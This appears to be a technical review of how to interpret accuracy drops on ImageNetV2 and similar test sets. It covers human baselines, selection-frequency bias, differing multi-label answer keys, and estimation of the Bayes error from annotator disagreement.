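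All five people misclassified the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two photographs, both of dogs, are in both groups. Different kinds of images are therefore hard for people and for models, which is one of the explanations considered earlier for why people score above the models' trend line.

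At least one model got eight of those ten photographs right. With 72 models, some of these answers may have been lucky, but FixRes also beat the average person across the original organisms, scoring about 96% to the person's 90%. We calculated these two scores from the results for all classes and for objects. The photographs evidently contained information about species and breed that most of the labelers couldn't use. Treating the average human score as the best possible one would therefore set the ceiling at least 6 points too low.

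Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. The paper notes that photographs may not be enough to separate similar breeds, especially if a dog is of mixed parentage. The official dog labels are still good, because they come from Flickr descriptions that the owners often wrote. An owner knows things about a dog that its picture doesn't show, so some of these labels may be impossible to recover from the photograph. We can't work out how many from human errors alone.

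For organisms, human scores are much weaker evidence about the cause of the drop. FixRes fell by about 6 points, to roughly 90%, while the average person stayed near 90%, so the best possible score could have fallen by as much as 10 points. Human E scored about 96% on the new organisms, which still allows a fall of about 4 points. That guarantees only 2 points of growth in the gap between FixRes and the best possible score, less than the sampling error. Any conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption about human skill. This assumption is fairly plausible, since people practised only on original photographs and their ignorance of dog breeds should hurt them about equally on both sets.

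The paper notes that its human scores are not the best possible and that longer training might improve them. Vasudevan and colleagues later showed that higher accuracy was possible when they rescored Human E's answers on the original photographs with an updated answer key. A newer model scored 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for Human E. The model led by 3 points on organisms, but Human E was still slightly better on objects.

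Even trained annotators can mislabel images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on difficult ImageNet photographs where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half of the cases. Scoring against expert labels may therefore understate the accuracy of a model that outperforms the experts, most likely on the animals that people find hardest to identify.

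### Do people prove that robust classifiers exist?

*Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* presents people's robustness as proof that classifiers with the same accuracy on both test sets exist. Equal accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since a program that picks one of the thousand classes at random scores 0.1% on both sets. The human scores, particularly those for objects, are good evidence for the more interesting claim that a classifier can be highly accurate on both.

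Human E's accuracy dropped by 0.7 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so the true drop could be 2 points. That would still be much smaller than the models' drops. Testing more people on the same photographs would not remove the uncertainty in Human E's drop, because much of it comes from which photographs were in the sample.

The labelers were researchers with unusual training and an interest in the result. This doesn't weaken the claim that such a classifier exists, since one person is enough to show that, though it would matter for a claim about people in general. The paper predicts that people with less training would start from a lower score, but leaves open whether their accuracy would be equally steady.

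The human results leave open whether a model could learn the same robustness from ImageNet's training photographs, because the five people had a lifetime of seeing objects from every angle before they studied the ImageNet classes. FixRes still lost 5.9 points despite training on a billion extra images of the ordinary kind. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes caption-trained models such as CLIP as about as robust as people across many shifts of ImageNet, but less accurate on ImageNet itself. No model in the 2020 study combined the accuracy of the best labelers with a drop as small as theirs.

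## Whether the two test sets were chosen and labelled alike

The calculations for ImageNetV2 assume that people chose and labelled its photographs in the same way as those in the original test set. If the labelling rules differed, the two scores would not be comparable. If people chose the photographs differently, the scores would still be comparable, but a drop could come from a larger share of hard photographs, even if the model handled each kind of photograph as well as before.

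### Three test sets from one pool

Recht and colleagues showed crowd workers candidate photographs from Flickr in grids of 48. Each grid had a target class, and at least ten workers ticked every photograph in it that they thought showed that class. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. The grids also contained photographs from the original test set, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for old and new photographs together.

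They then built three test sets from the same candidates, each with ten photographs per class. For ImageNetV2, the set discussed so far, they matched the spread of selection frequencies in the original test set. If 30% of the original photographs of a class had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, three of the ten new ones came from that range. For the second set, they required a frequency of at least 0.7, and for the third, they took the ten most-selected photographs in each class. They checked all three sets by hand and removed photographs with wrong labels.

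| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Most-selected photographs | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Average accuracy varied by about 14 points, even though the photographs came from the same pool and the models were the same. That is roughly the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks of similar accuracy. Recht and colleagues add that they could have built a test set with even lower scores from correctly labelled photographs that, on average, more than half of the workers selected.

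Models do worse on photographs that fewer workers select. This makes the drop on ImageNetV2 harder to explain, because workers selected its photographs slightly more often, on average, than those in the original test set.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained most of the discrepancy. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a photograph's true selection frequency, which is the share of all such workers who would select it. Two collections matched on that estimate can therefore still differ in true selection frequency.

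Their analogy uses two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These have the same record as the rigged coins, so nobody could tell the two kinds apart from those flips, but about half of the fair coins' next flips will be tails.

ImageNet's creators had already discarded photographs that few workers selected, whereas the candidates for the new test set were mostly unfiltered search results. If eight of ten workers select a photograph from each source, the new one's true selection frequency is probably lower, because chance is more likely to have raised its score.

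Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. True selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameters are α and β for the candidates, and α + 1 and β for the original photographs. If the researchers knew each candidate's true frequency s, they would accept it with a probability proportional to s. Matching on the answers of n workers replaces s with

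(n × s + α) / (n + α + β)

With ten workers and α = β = 2, a candidate that 20% of all workers would select gets into the new test set 43% more often than it should, and one that 90% would select gets in 13% less often than it should. Of the new test set, 71% follows the intended distribution and 29% follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, that second share would be 9%.

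To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each photograph in ImageNetV2 and in a subset of the original test set, mixing old and new photographs in the same grids. On average, workers selected the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the original photographs and 73% for the new ones. Both rates rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid about twice as much and admitted only workers with good records, but the new photographs went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

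The change of workers can't be the whole reason, because the same bias appears in Recht and colleagues' data. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five answers per candidate and held out the rest. The new set's average selection frequency was 0.71, the same as the original's, when measured with the answers used for matching, but 0.69 when measured with the held-out answers. Using five workers instead of ten also widened the gap in model accuracy from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise were responsible. When the group used some of the held-out answers to remove the least-selected candidates before matching, models scored about 3 points higher on the resulting set, although its measured selection frequency hardly changed.

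The group then estimated how accurate models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same distribution of true selection frequencies as the original test set. Reweighting the photographs by the 40 workers' answers cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because even 40 answers are noisy, the group also applied a standard statistical correction, which reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and fitted a model of the true frequencies, which reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. By this last estimate, the difference in selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

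Selection may also account for part of the unexplained 3.6 points. The original photographs had satisfied both ImageNet's first workers and the workers who judged them years later, who may have applied slightly different standards, while the new photographs had to satisfy only the later workers. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure this effect or separate it from any remaining effect of tuning to the old test set. After their correction, an extra point on the original test set goes with about 1.01 points on the new one instead of 1.13. Later models still keep their gains, but they no longer clearly gain more on the new photographs than on the old.

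### Rarely selected photographs need not be ambiguous

The five trained labelers did about equally well on both test sets, even though workers selected the new photographs less often. Selection frequency measures how a hurried, untrained person responds to a photograph, which depends on more than how ambiguous the photograph is. A lower selection frequency therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the task became harder for everyone, or that the 8.1-point drop reflects a rise in Bayes error.

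Suppose 60% of workers select each of two photographs. One shows a small hammer in a crowded toolbox, and 40% of workers overlook it. Anyone who looks closely can see the hammer, so the photograph adds nothing to the Bayes error. The other shows a stretch of water labelled "lakeshore". Among photographs that look just like it, 60% show lakes and 40% show the sea, so even the best predictor is wrong on 40% of them. The two photographs have the same selection frequency, but only the second is ambiguous. Recht and colleagues suggest that less-selected images may be harder for models because of small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters, all of which a careful person could cope with.

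A difference in how the photographs were selected can therefore explain a drop that is entirely excess error. Suppose the best possible score is 100% on every photograph, and people score 97% whether or not workers often miss the object. A model scores 95% on photographs that nearly all workers select and 60% on those that many miss. If the share of often-missed photographs rises from 10% to 30%, people still score 97%, but the model falls from 91.5% to 84.5%. The choice of photographs explains the whole 7-point drop, which is all added excess error because the best possible score is still 100%.

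The model in this example has not become worse at either kind of photograph. It was always weak on the often-missed ones, and the original test set contained few of them. The human scores are evidence that models make avoidable mistakes, but much of the drop on ImageNetV2 may likewise come from weaknesses the models already had on the original test set, rather than from trouble with new photographs.

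Some of the 8.1 points may reflect real ambiguity. Engstrom and colleagues scored models against ImageNet's single official labels, and workers may be less likely to select a cluttered photograph that has several valid labels. The 5 to 8 points that models lost in the trained labelers' study already account for such photographs. We can't find how much of that multi-label drop comes from selection by subtracting the unexplained 3.6 points, because they are part of a different drop.

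The source of the new photographs shown to the trained labelers is also uncertain. *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* drew on all three new sets for its review of model predictions, but Anzaku and colleagues note that it does not specify where its sample of 1,000 came from. If the sample had come evenly from all three, models would have lost only about 4 points on average under the official labels. They lost more than that even under the more lenient multi-label scoring, so most of the sample probably came from the matched set.

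### Answer keys from different annotators

Anzaku and colleagues instead attribute the reported drop largely to scoring each image against a single label. They tested 315 models on both full test sets. Under the official labels, the models scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than 1 point.

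This conclusion depends on the two sets of labels being equally generous, and they came from different projects. For the original test set, Anzaku and colleagues used the labels Beyer and colleagues collected for *Are we done with ImageNet?*. Six models proposed labels, about seven per photograph, and five crowd workers judged each proposal. The workers were told to answer "yes" only if they were 95% sure. About half of the photographs kept only their official label, without human review, because all six models agreed with it.

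The answer key for ImageNetV2 came from Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. One strong model, EVA-02, proposed 20 labels for every photograph, and two annotators reviewed each photograph with the help of example pictures. If the annotators disagreed with each other or left out the official label, as happened for 6,425 of the 10,000 photographs, a more experienced annotator reviewed the photograph again and could add labels.

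As expected, the second project found more labels per photograph. In the data used for the comparison, 16% of photographs in the original test set have several labels, compared with 48% in ImageNetV2. The average number of labels per photograph is about 1.2 in the original set and 1.9 in ImageNetV2.

If the new test set has a more complete answer key than the original, it can hide part of a real drop in accuracy. Suppose a model names the official object in 75% of the original photographs and 65% of the new ones, and names another valid object in a further 10% of each. With complete keys, it would score 85% and 75%, a drop of 10 points. If the original key accepts only half of those other valid answers and the new key accepts them all, the model scores 80% and 75%, an apparent drop of 5 points.

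Beyer and colleagues discarded 3,163 original photographs, about 6%, because no label passed their review, while the annotators of ImageNetV2 found no label for only 1.3% of its photographs. Removing more doubtful photographs from the original test set probably raises scores there and widens the gap between the two sets. It is hard to say how much this offsets the effect of the extra labels.

Other counts suggest that 16% is too low for the original test set. The table compares four of them.

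| Annotators | Original test set: several labels | ImageNetV2: several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2020 | 16% | |
| In-house annotators, 2024 | | 48% |
| Trained reviewers, 2020, same procedure for both | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Trained annotators, 2026 | 33.3% | |

The trained reviewers' figures come from the human-accuracy study and cover 1,000 photographs from each set. They are probably higher than the study's figure of 18.2% for a larger sample because the final review of the test photographs added many labels. At this sample size, the 4.4-point difference between the sets is barely larger than chance would usually produce.

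The 2026 figure is from Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the whole original test set. They first asked annotators to mark every object they could find, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings. The number of labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they limited the labels to objects that stand out immediately. Two careful projects could therefore easily arrive at different counts for the same photographs.

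The choice between these counts makes a large difference. If the 16% and 48% counts were both right, a predictor that recognises every valid label but has to guess which one is official would miss the official label on about 9% of the original photographs and 30% of the new ones, a drop of 21 points. With the trained reviewers' counts, the drop would be only about 2.5 points. Real models can do better than such guessing. Beyer and colleagues found that choosing at random among the valid labels would give about 30% accuracy on the class "desktop computer", where two of their models scored 71%. The smaller drops that models showed are therefore consistent with the 21-point figure, but the difference between 21 and 2.5 points shows how much an uneven count could exaggerate the role of multiple labels.

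The best check is to have the same people apply the same rules to both sets. The human-accuracy study did this, and the models it tested still did worse on the new photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues later reviewed apparent mistakes by ViT-3B, a large model from 2022. Their panel accepted the model's answer as correct in 44% of the apparent mistakes on original photographs and 47% of those it sampled from ImageNetV2. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the review gives no sign that the human-accuracy study's labels were much worse for one set than for the other.

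Two answer keys can exaggerate a drop even if they are equally incomplete. If the same percentages applied to FixRes, the best model in the human-accuracy study, its error would fall from 4.5% to 2.5% on the original photographs and from 10.4% to 5.5% on the new ones, making its drop about 3 points instead of 5.9. This estimate is rough because the reviewers had already checked many of the answers that earlier models gave, and the share for the new photographs comes from a small sample.

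Anzaku and colleagues are therefore right that single labels inflate the drop, but they can't establish that it nearly disappears, because their answer keys for the two test sets were made by different procedures. Some of the 78 models may really have closed the gap, since they include newer models than the human-accuracy study did, some trained on much more varied data. Testing this would require scoring those models on both test sets with keys made by the same procedure.

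### Filtering by people

Requiring people to agree on a label makes a test set cleaner, but it also ensures high human scores, because it removes photographs that people often get wrong. Suppose half of the photographs in a pool are clear to everyone, and people identify each of the others correctly 60% of the time. People would score 80% on the whole pool. If researchers keep only photographs that ten out of ten workers label correctly, they will keep nearly all of the clear photographs but only about 0.6% of the others. A new group of people would score almost 100% on the remaining photographs.

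That score is still a lower bound on the best possible score for the filtered photographs. If a model scores 85% on them, about 15 points of its error are avoidable. For the whole pool, however, we know from the human scores only that the best possible score is at least 80%. The discarded photographs might be ambiguous, or they might just require more skill than the workers had, and we can't tell which from a high human score on the filtered set.

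Both ImageNet test sets went through such a filter. The original contains only photographs that a convincing majority of workers had selected, and the human-accuracy study also excluded photographs with unclear labels. The near-perfect human scores on objects therefore apply to photographs that people had already found recognisable, not to Flickr uploads in general. The comparison with models is still fair for those photographs because people and models classified the same ones.

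Accuracy also depends on how strict the filter is. On average, models scored 2.1 points higher on the set of most-selected photographs than on the original test set, but 11.8 points lower on the matched set. A researcher who built only the easier set might have concluded that models had no trouble with new photographs.

The human baseline should also come from different people than those who did the filtering. A photograph that passes because all ten workers happened to select it will usually do a little worse with the next ten. Engstrom and colleagues' separate answers showed this effect when the measured frequency fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Using the filtering workers' answers as the baseline would overstate human accuracy and could put the supposed lower bound above the best possible score.

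### Filtering by models

Researchers can also select photographs because particular models get them wrong, which makes those models' low scores a product of the selection. ImageNet-M, which Vasudevan and colleagues built from the original ImageNet test set, is an extreme case. They started with mistakes by ViT-3B that would be obvious to a person who knew the classes, and kept 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made such mistakes. ViT-3B scores 0% on this set and about 98% on the larger collection it came from, although the photographs in both come from the same source.

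The other three models used in the selection got 9, 19 and 24 of the 68 photographs right. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet, got between 10 and 25 right, so some networks with far lower accuracy on ordinary photographs got more right than ViT-3B. A newer model not used in the selection got 42 right. Vasudevan and colleagues warn that future models may easily do well on a set chosen this way, and that ImageNet-A has the same problem because it contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified.

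People should score very high on ImageNet-M, because the panel kept only mistakes that people would find obvious. This selection guaranteed a large gap between people and the selected models. The gap shows that the models make avoidable mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are. The 68 photographs are about 0.3% of the roughly 20,000 they came from.

Without such a human review, selecting the examples a model appears to get wrong also selects mislabelled ones, because a correct answer looks like a mistake when the label is wrong. A test set made from all of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes would have seemed very difficult, partly because many of its labels would have been wrong.

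Filtering by models matters less when researchers apply it to both test sets, as Recht and colleagues did in their CIFAR-10 experiment with graduate students. The filtering did not obviously favour the old photographs or the new ones, so the students' similar scores were still some evidence that people found the two sets about equally hard.

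## Label ambiguity and the gap between one person and the best possible score

A person can make no mistakes and still score below the best possible predictor when competent people label the same item differently, for instance when they judge whether a comment is ironic. The best predictor always gives the most common label, so it outscores a person who sometimes gives a less common one. The gap depends on how ambiguous the items are, so a shift that makes items more ambiguous can violate the human skill assumption.

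### One person's label against another's

Suppose a task has two possible labels, and a share p of annotators would give the majority label to each item. The answer key contains the label of one annotator picked at random. A second, equally competent person matches the key if both give the majority label or both give the minority label, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor that always gives the majority label matches the key with probability p, and no predictor can do better. The person therefore falls short of the best possible score by

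p − agreement = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

| Share giving the majority label | One person's score | Best possible score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 8 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 12 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 8 |

The gap is zero when all annotators agree. It is also zero when they split evenly, because even the best predictor can then only guess. It is largest when three quarters of annotators give the majority label.

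If a shift makes the items more ambiguous, so that p falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the human score drops by 14 points but the best possible score drops by only 10. The human drop then overstates how much harder the task became. This is harmless because it only makes the growth in a model's excess error that we can guarantee smaller than it could be.

If p falls from 0.75 to 0.6 instead, the human score drops by 10.5 points and the best possible score by 15. People are then 8 points below the best possible score instead of 12.5, so the human skill assumption fails. A model that always gave the majority label would fall from 75% to 60% with no excess error on either test set. Anyone who relied on the assumption would wrongly conclude that at least 4.5 points of that drop came from an increase in excess error.

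The turning point is at 75%. Above it, each point that p loses costs people more than a point, and below it, less.

Real test sets mix clear and ambiguous items. If annotators split evenly on 36% of the items and all agree on the rest, one person and the best predictor both score 82%. A human score of 82% is therefore consistent with a best possible score anywhere from 82% to 90%.

### Bounds from the disagreement rate

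That range follows from a general rule for tasks with two labels. Let q be the share of annotators who give an item its minority label. The best predictor is wrong on that item with probability q, and two annotators disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The Bayes error e is the average of q over all items, and the disagreement rate d is the average of 2q(1 − q).

Since q is at most one half, 2(1 − q) is at least 1, so two annotators disagree at least as often as the best predictor errs (e ≤ d).

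The other bound comes from the shape of 2q(1 − q), which rises more and more slowly as q grows. For a given average of q, such a curve has its highest average when q is the same for every item. This means that d ≤ 2e(1 − e), and solving for e gives

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ e ≤ d

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the same relation in 1967 for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new item the label of the most similar training item. With unlimited training data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one. If label probabilities also change smoothly with the input, the rule's error rate approaches d, the chance that two independent labels of one input differ. Cover and Hart showed that this limit is at least e and at most 2e(1 − e), so it is never more than twice the Bayes error. In principle, a nearest-neighbour classifier's error could therefore be used to estimate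 the disagreement rate without labelling any item twice. With limited data, however, the error can be well above d, which would make the lower bound on the Bayes error too high.

The bounds are often too wide to explain a drop. Suppose annotators disagree on 10% of the original items and 18% of the shifted ones. The Bayes error is then between 5.3% and 10% on the original test set and between 10% and 18% on the shifted one, so it may have risen by anywhere from 0 to nearly 13 points. If a model's accuracy fell by 15 points, only about 2 of those points must come from higher excess error.

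Disagreement among annotators limits the best possible score only because the answer key consists of their own answers. If the key came from another source, as it does for the retinal photographs, people could disagree about half of the items while a network got nearly all of them right.

### Agreement as an alleged upper limit

The bound e ≤ d implies that agreement is a lower bound on the best possible score, not an upper one. This is true for any number of labels. If annotators choose the labels with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two of them agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is never more than the largest share, and the largest share is the best possible score.

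A real model may still fall short of it. To explore when this happens, Richie and colleagues extended the simulation described earlier. They varied how consistent the two annotators were, how far apart their thresholds were, how much information the model lacked, and whether the model answered partly at random, as the annotators did. The model's average score exceeded the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked a variable that the annotators had used, and in seven of them it also answered partly at random.

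The model's lead over individual annotators grew as their thresholds differed more. It learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

Annotator agreement does help predict a model's score. In the simpler simulation, runs with higher agreement tended to have higher model scores (r = 0.48). Boguslav and Cohen found a similar pattern in published language-processing systems, with a rank correlation of 0.81 among systems that scored above the annotators' agreement and 0.65 among those that did not. Richie and colleagues suggest that this correlation, together with the weakness of older models, made agreement look like a ceiling on model scores. They add that some authors who call it a ceiling may mean only that low agreement predicts low scores.

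*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018), which predates these simulations, makes the main counter-argument, that a classifier that beats a reasonable model of a human may not really be better, because it may have learned noise in the dataset. The paper concludes that a commonly used dataset for detecting controversial topics was exhausted, and that researchers would need more labels to tell better methods apart.

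This warning is sound for very high scores, but agreement between annotators is too low a threshold. When 90% of annotators give the majority label on each item, a model can score 90% by always predicting that label, compared with 82% for people, without learning any noise. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the input contains no information about which items the key's annotator labelled differently from the majority.

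Labels can also differ from the hidden truth they are supposed to record. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that a model's accuracy against the combined labels of several annotators can serve as a lower bound on its accuracy against the true labels. This bound doesn't hold if the model shares the annotators' mistakes. A model trained on labels from the same people might repeat an error that most of them make, and that error would count as correct.

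### Estimating the Bayes error from several labels

With many labels per item, we can estimate each item's minority share instead of relying on the overall disagreement rate. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, proposed averaging these shares to estimate the lowest possible error rate. If ten people split 10–0 on one item, 9–1 on another and 6–4 on a third, the estimate is (0 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3, or about 17%. The method requires only the labels, not a model or the items themselves. It covers two classes, and Jeong, Cardone and Dytso later extended the idea to more.

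The estimate is too low when items have few labels, because the minority answer among three people is often the majority answer among everyone. With one label per item, the estimate is always zero. With two or three, it averages exactly half the disagreement rate, d, so it contains no more information than d.

| Share giving the majority label | True Bayes error | Average estimate, 2 or 3 labels | Average estimate, 10 labels |
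|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 75% | 25% | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 35.3% |

The bias is larger for more ambiguous items, so it affects the comparison between two test sets even if both have the same number of labels per item. If the majority share falls from 75% to 60%, the Bayes error rises by 15 points, but an estimate from three labels rises by only about 5. Most of the added ambiguity would then look like a weakness of the model.

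Fifty labels per item are usually enough to estimate the lowest possible error rate. For CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each image in the original CIFAR-10 test set. Ishida and colleagues could guarantee only that the estimate's bias on this dataset was below 56 percentage points, a limit too loose to be useful. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* lowered the limit to less than 0.3 points by taking into account that few of the images are close to an even split between labels. The paper also proves that the estimate is never too high on average, as long as the annotators' labels follow the same probabilities as the labels in the answer key.

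### Estimates above a model's error rate

On CIFAR-10H, the annotators' labels did not follow those probabilities. Ishida and colleagues split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways and compared their estimates of the Bayes error with the test error of a Vision Transformer, a strong image model. The model's error was lower than the estimate in all four cases. On a task close to telling animals from vehicles, it misclassified 0.05% of the images. No predictor can have an error rate below the true Bayes error, and chance can't explain such a large and consistent difference, so something was wrong with either the model's score or the estimate.

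The researchers first suspected the model's score. The CIFAR-10 test set contains copies and near-copies of training images, which a model could have memorised. But the error stayed below the estimate when they used a version without those copies. It even stayed below it on Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 test set, where the model did much worse. (This last comparison is loose, because CIFAR-10H covers only the original images, and the new ones may be more or less ambiguous.)

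CIFAR-10's official labels came mostly from web searches. Its creators searched for pictures of each class, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and had workers remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the tiny images and had to choose among ten classes. Their disagreement reflects how hard those images are for people, but the model's low error shows that the images still contain enough information to recover nearly every official label.

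Ishida and colleagues then scored the model against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H annotators. If 80% of them call an image an animal, a model that gives that answer is marked wrong 20% of the time, even if it matches the official label. Scored this way, the model's error was about equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. They did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using labels they had collected themselves. A standard network had an error of 3.85%, compared with an estimated Bayes error of 3.48%.

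These results show that both models were close to the best possible score at predicting annotators' answers, but they can't confirm that the estimates are right. When the labels are drawn from the same answers as the estimate, any prediction is wrong on an item at least as often as that item's minority share. Therefore, except by chance in the draw, the model's error could not have fallen below the estimate, even if the estimate was poor.

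### Correcting labels gathered under other conditions

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* offers a correction that also uses the official labels. It sorts the images by the share of annotators who chose "animal", from lowest to highest. It then replaces these shares with new probabilities that minimize squared error against the official labels and never decrease along the sorted list, a method called isotonic calibration. As before, the estimate is the average across images of the smaller of the two class probabilities.

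Suppose the animal shares for six images are 10%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The uncorrected estimate is about 27%. If the first three images are officially labeled "vehicle" and the last three "animal", the new probabilities are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate falls to zero. If the official labels of the third and fourth images are swapped, both images get a probability of one half, and the estimate is about 17%.

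The correction requires the annotators' vote shares to rank the images correctly. It still works if people are far too unsure about tiny pictures, as long as an image that is more likely to be an animal also gets more votes for "animal". The paper proves that, under this condition, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of items grows. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were far more plausible than the original one.

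A method can match the official labels on average and still overestimate the Bayes error. If half of the images show animals and a method gives every image a 50% probability of showing one, its probabilities match the overall frequency. Its estimate of the Bayes error is 50%, even if every image is obvious. On Fashion-MNIST, one method that grouped the images into 25 bins gave an estimate well above a real network's error.

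Nobody knows the true Bayes error of these datasets, so the paper also tested the methods by replacing some labels with random ones. If a two-class task has Bayes error e and a share r of its labels is made random, the Bayes error becomes r/2 + (1 − r) × e, and a good estimate should rise accordingly. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most datasets.

If annotators rank the images wrongly, the corrected estimate tends to be too high. It is in effect the error rate of a predictor that sees only the annotators' votes, and such a predictor can't beat the best one that sees the images. One minus the corrected estimate is thus another lower bound on the best possible score, with the votes of a whole crowd in place of one person's answer. (With few items, the new probabilities can also fit the official labels too closely, which pushes the estimate down.)

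### Three annotators per text

Few datasets have 50 labels per item. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines how much we can learn from far fewer. Its main dataset is GoEmotions, which has nearly 58,000 texts. An average of 3.4 people labelled each text, choosing from 27 emotions and neutral.

With the emotions grouped into seven classes, Inoshita estimated the Bayes error at 25.8% when using the annotators' label shares directly and at 39.1% with a method that corrects strongly for small samples. A representative classifier had an error rate of 38.8% against the label of one randomly chosen annotator. The classifier therefore appears to have 13 points left to gain under the first estimate but to have already reached the limit under the second.

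Inoshita also tried removing disagreement that seemed to come from careless annotation. Across all the methods, estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a warning about the estimate or the scoring, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The only claim that held for every method and setting was that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

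Even that figure depends on which errors count as unavoidable. No model can predict a careless label in the answer key, even though such a label is not a sign of ambiguity. The lowest estimates leave out these labels, so they measure ambiguity better than they measure the best possible score against the actual key.

More annotators per text should narrow the gap between the two estimates. For GoEmotions with four classes, the estimates were 22.7% and 32.8%, about 10 points apart. For BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with 8.5 annotators per text, they were about 5 points apart. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the number of annotators may not fully explain the smaller gap.

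Ishida and colleagues' method gives estimates at the low end of the range when labels are scarce. Inoshita applied it to GoEmotions, treating each emotion and neutral as a separate yes-or-no question, and estimated an average Bayes error of 2.7%. Correcting for the small number of annotators raised this to 3.7%, and the highest estimate was 11.2%.

### Comparisons that mislead

The best possible score also depends on how many people's labels go into the key. These are the scores when 90% of annotators give the majority label to every item:

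| Answer key | One person | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | 82% | 90% |
| Majority of three annotators | 87.8% | 97.2% |
| Majority of very many annotators | 90% | 100% |

Researchers often score people against each other but score models against a majority or an average. In this example, a model could score 97.2% against the majority of three annotators while people agree with each other 82% of the time. A person scored against the same majority would be only about 9 points behind the model, although the two figures differ by 15 points.

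In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for about 80 trained raters who scored the fluency of English learners' speech. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39, while the correlation between one rater and the average of all raters was 0.62, because individual quirks largely cancel out in an average. Uehara's automated system reached 0.82 against that average. The fair comparison is with 0.62, since comparing 0.82 with 0.39 makes the system look more than twice as good as a person. Its lead is smaller still over the median rater, who reached 0.73, and it beat 81% of the raters.

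*SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores models against the average of at least three people's ratings of scientific figures. It reports agreement between pairs of people as the "rater ceiling", but notes that this agreement and a model's score against the average measure different things. A model could well exceed such a ceiling without rating figures better than any of the people.

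Agreement statistics cause similar confusion. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews the common ones and warns that their values are not always comparable. Cohen's kappa, for example, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If annotators agree on 82% of items and use both labels equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If they still agree on 82% of items but 85% of all labels belong to one class, chance agreement is 74.5% and kappa is only 0.29. A shift that only makes one class more common can therefore look like a large rise in ambiguity.

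Some researchers score a model's stated probabilities against all of an item's labels, which requires more of the model than accuracy does. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) explains that accuracy treats an item with a 51% chance of a label the same as one with a 99% chance, while a score such as log loss rewards telling them apart. A drop in one of these scores can't be compared with a change in the Bayes error, because the Bayes error concerns accuracy.

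### Measuring ambiguity on both test sets

To find out how much of a model's drop comes from ambiguity, researchers should collect several labels per item on both test sets under the same conditions. As in the ImageNet study, one group of people can label a shuffled mix of random items from both sets, seeing only what the model sees. Both sets should also use the same list of classes, because finer distinctions leave more room for disagreement. In GoEmotions, both estimates were higher for seven classes than for four.

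Every item should get the same number of labels, preferably dozens. If the original items had 50 labels each and the new ones only three, the new test set would seem less ambiguous than it is. More items also make the estimate more precise. By Ishida and colleagues' formula, even if the minority shares were known exactly, an estimate from 1,000 items could be off by about 2 points at 95% confidence, and one from 10,000 items by about 0.7.

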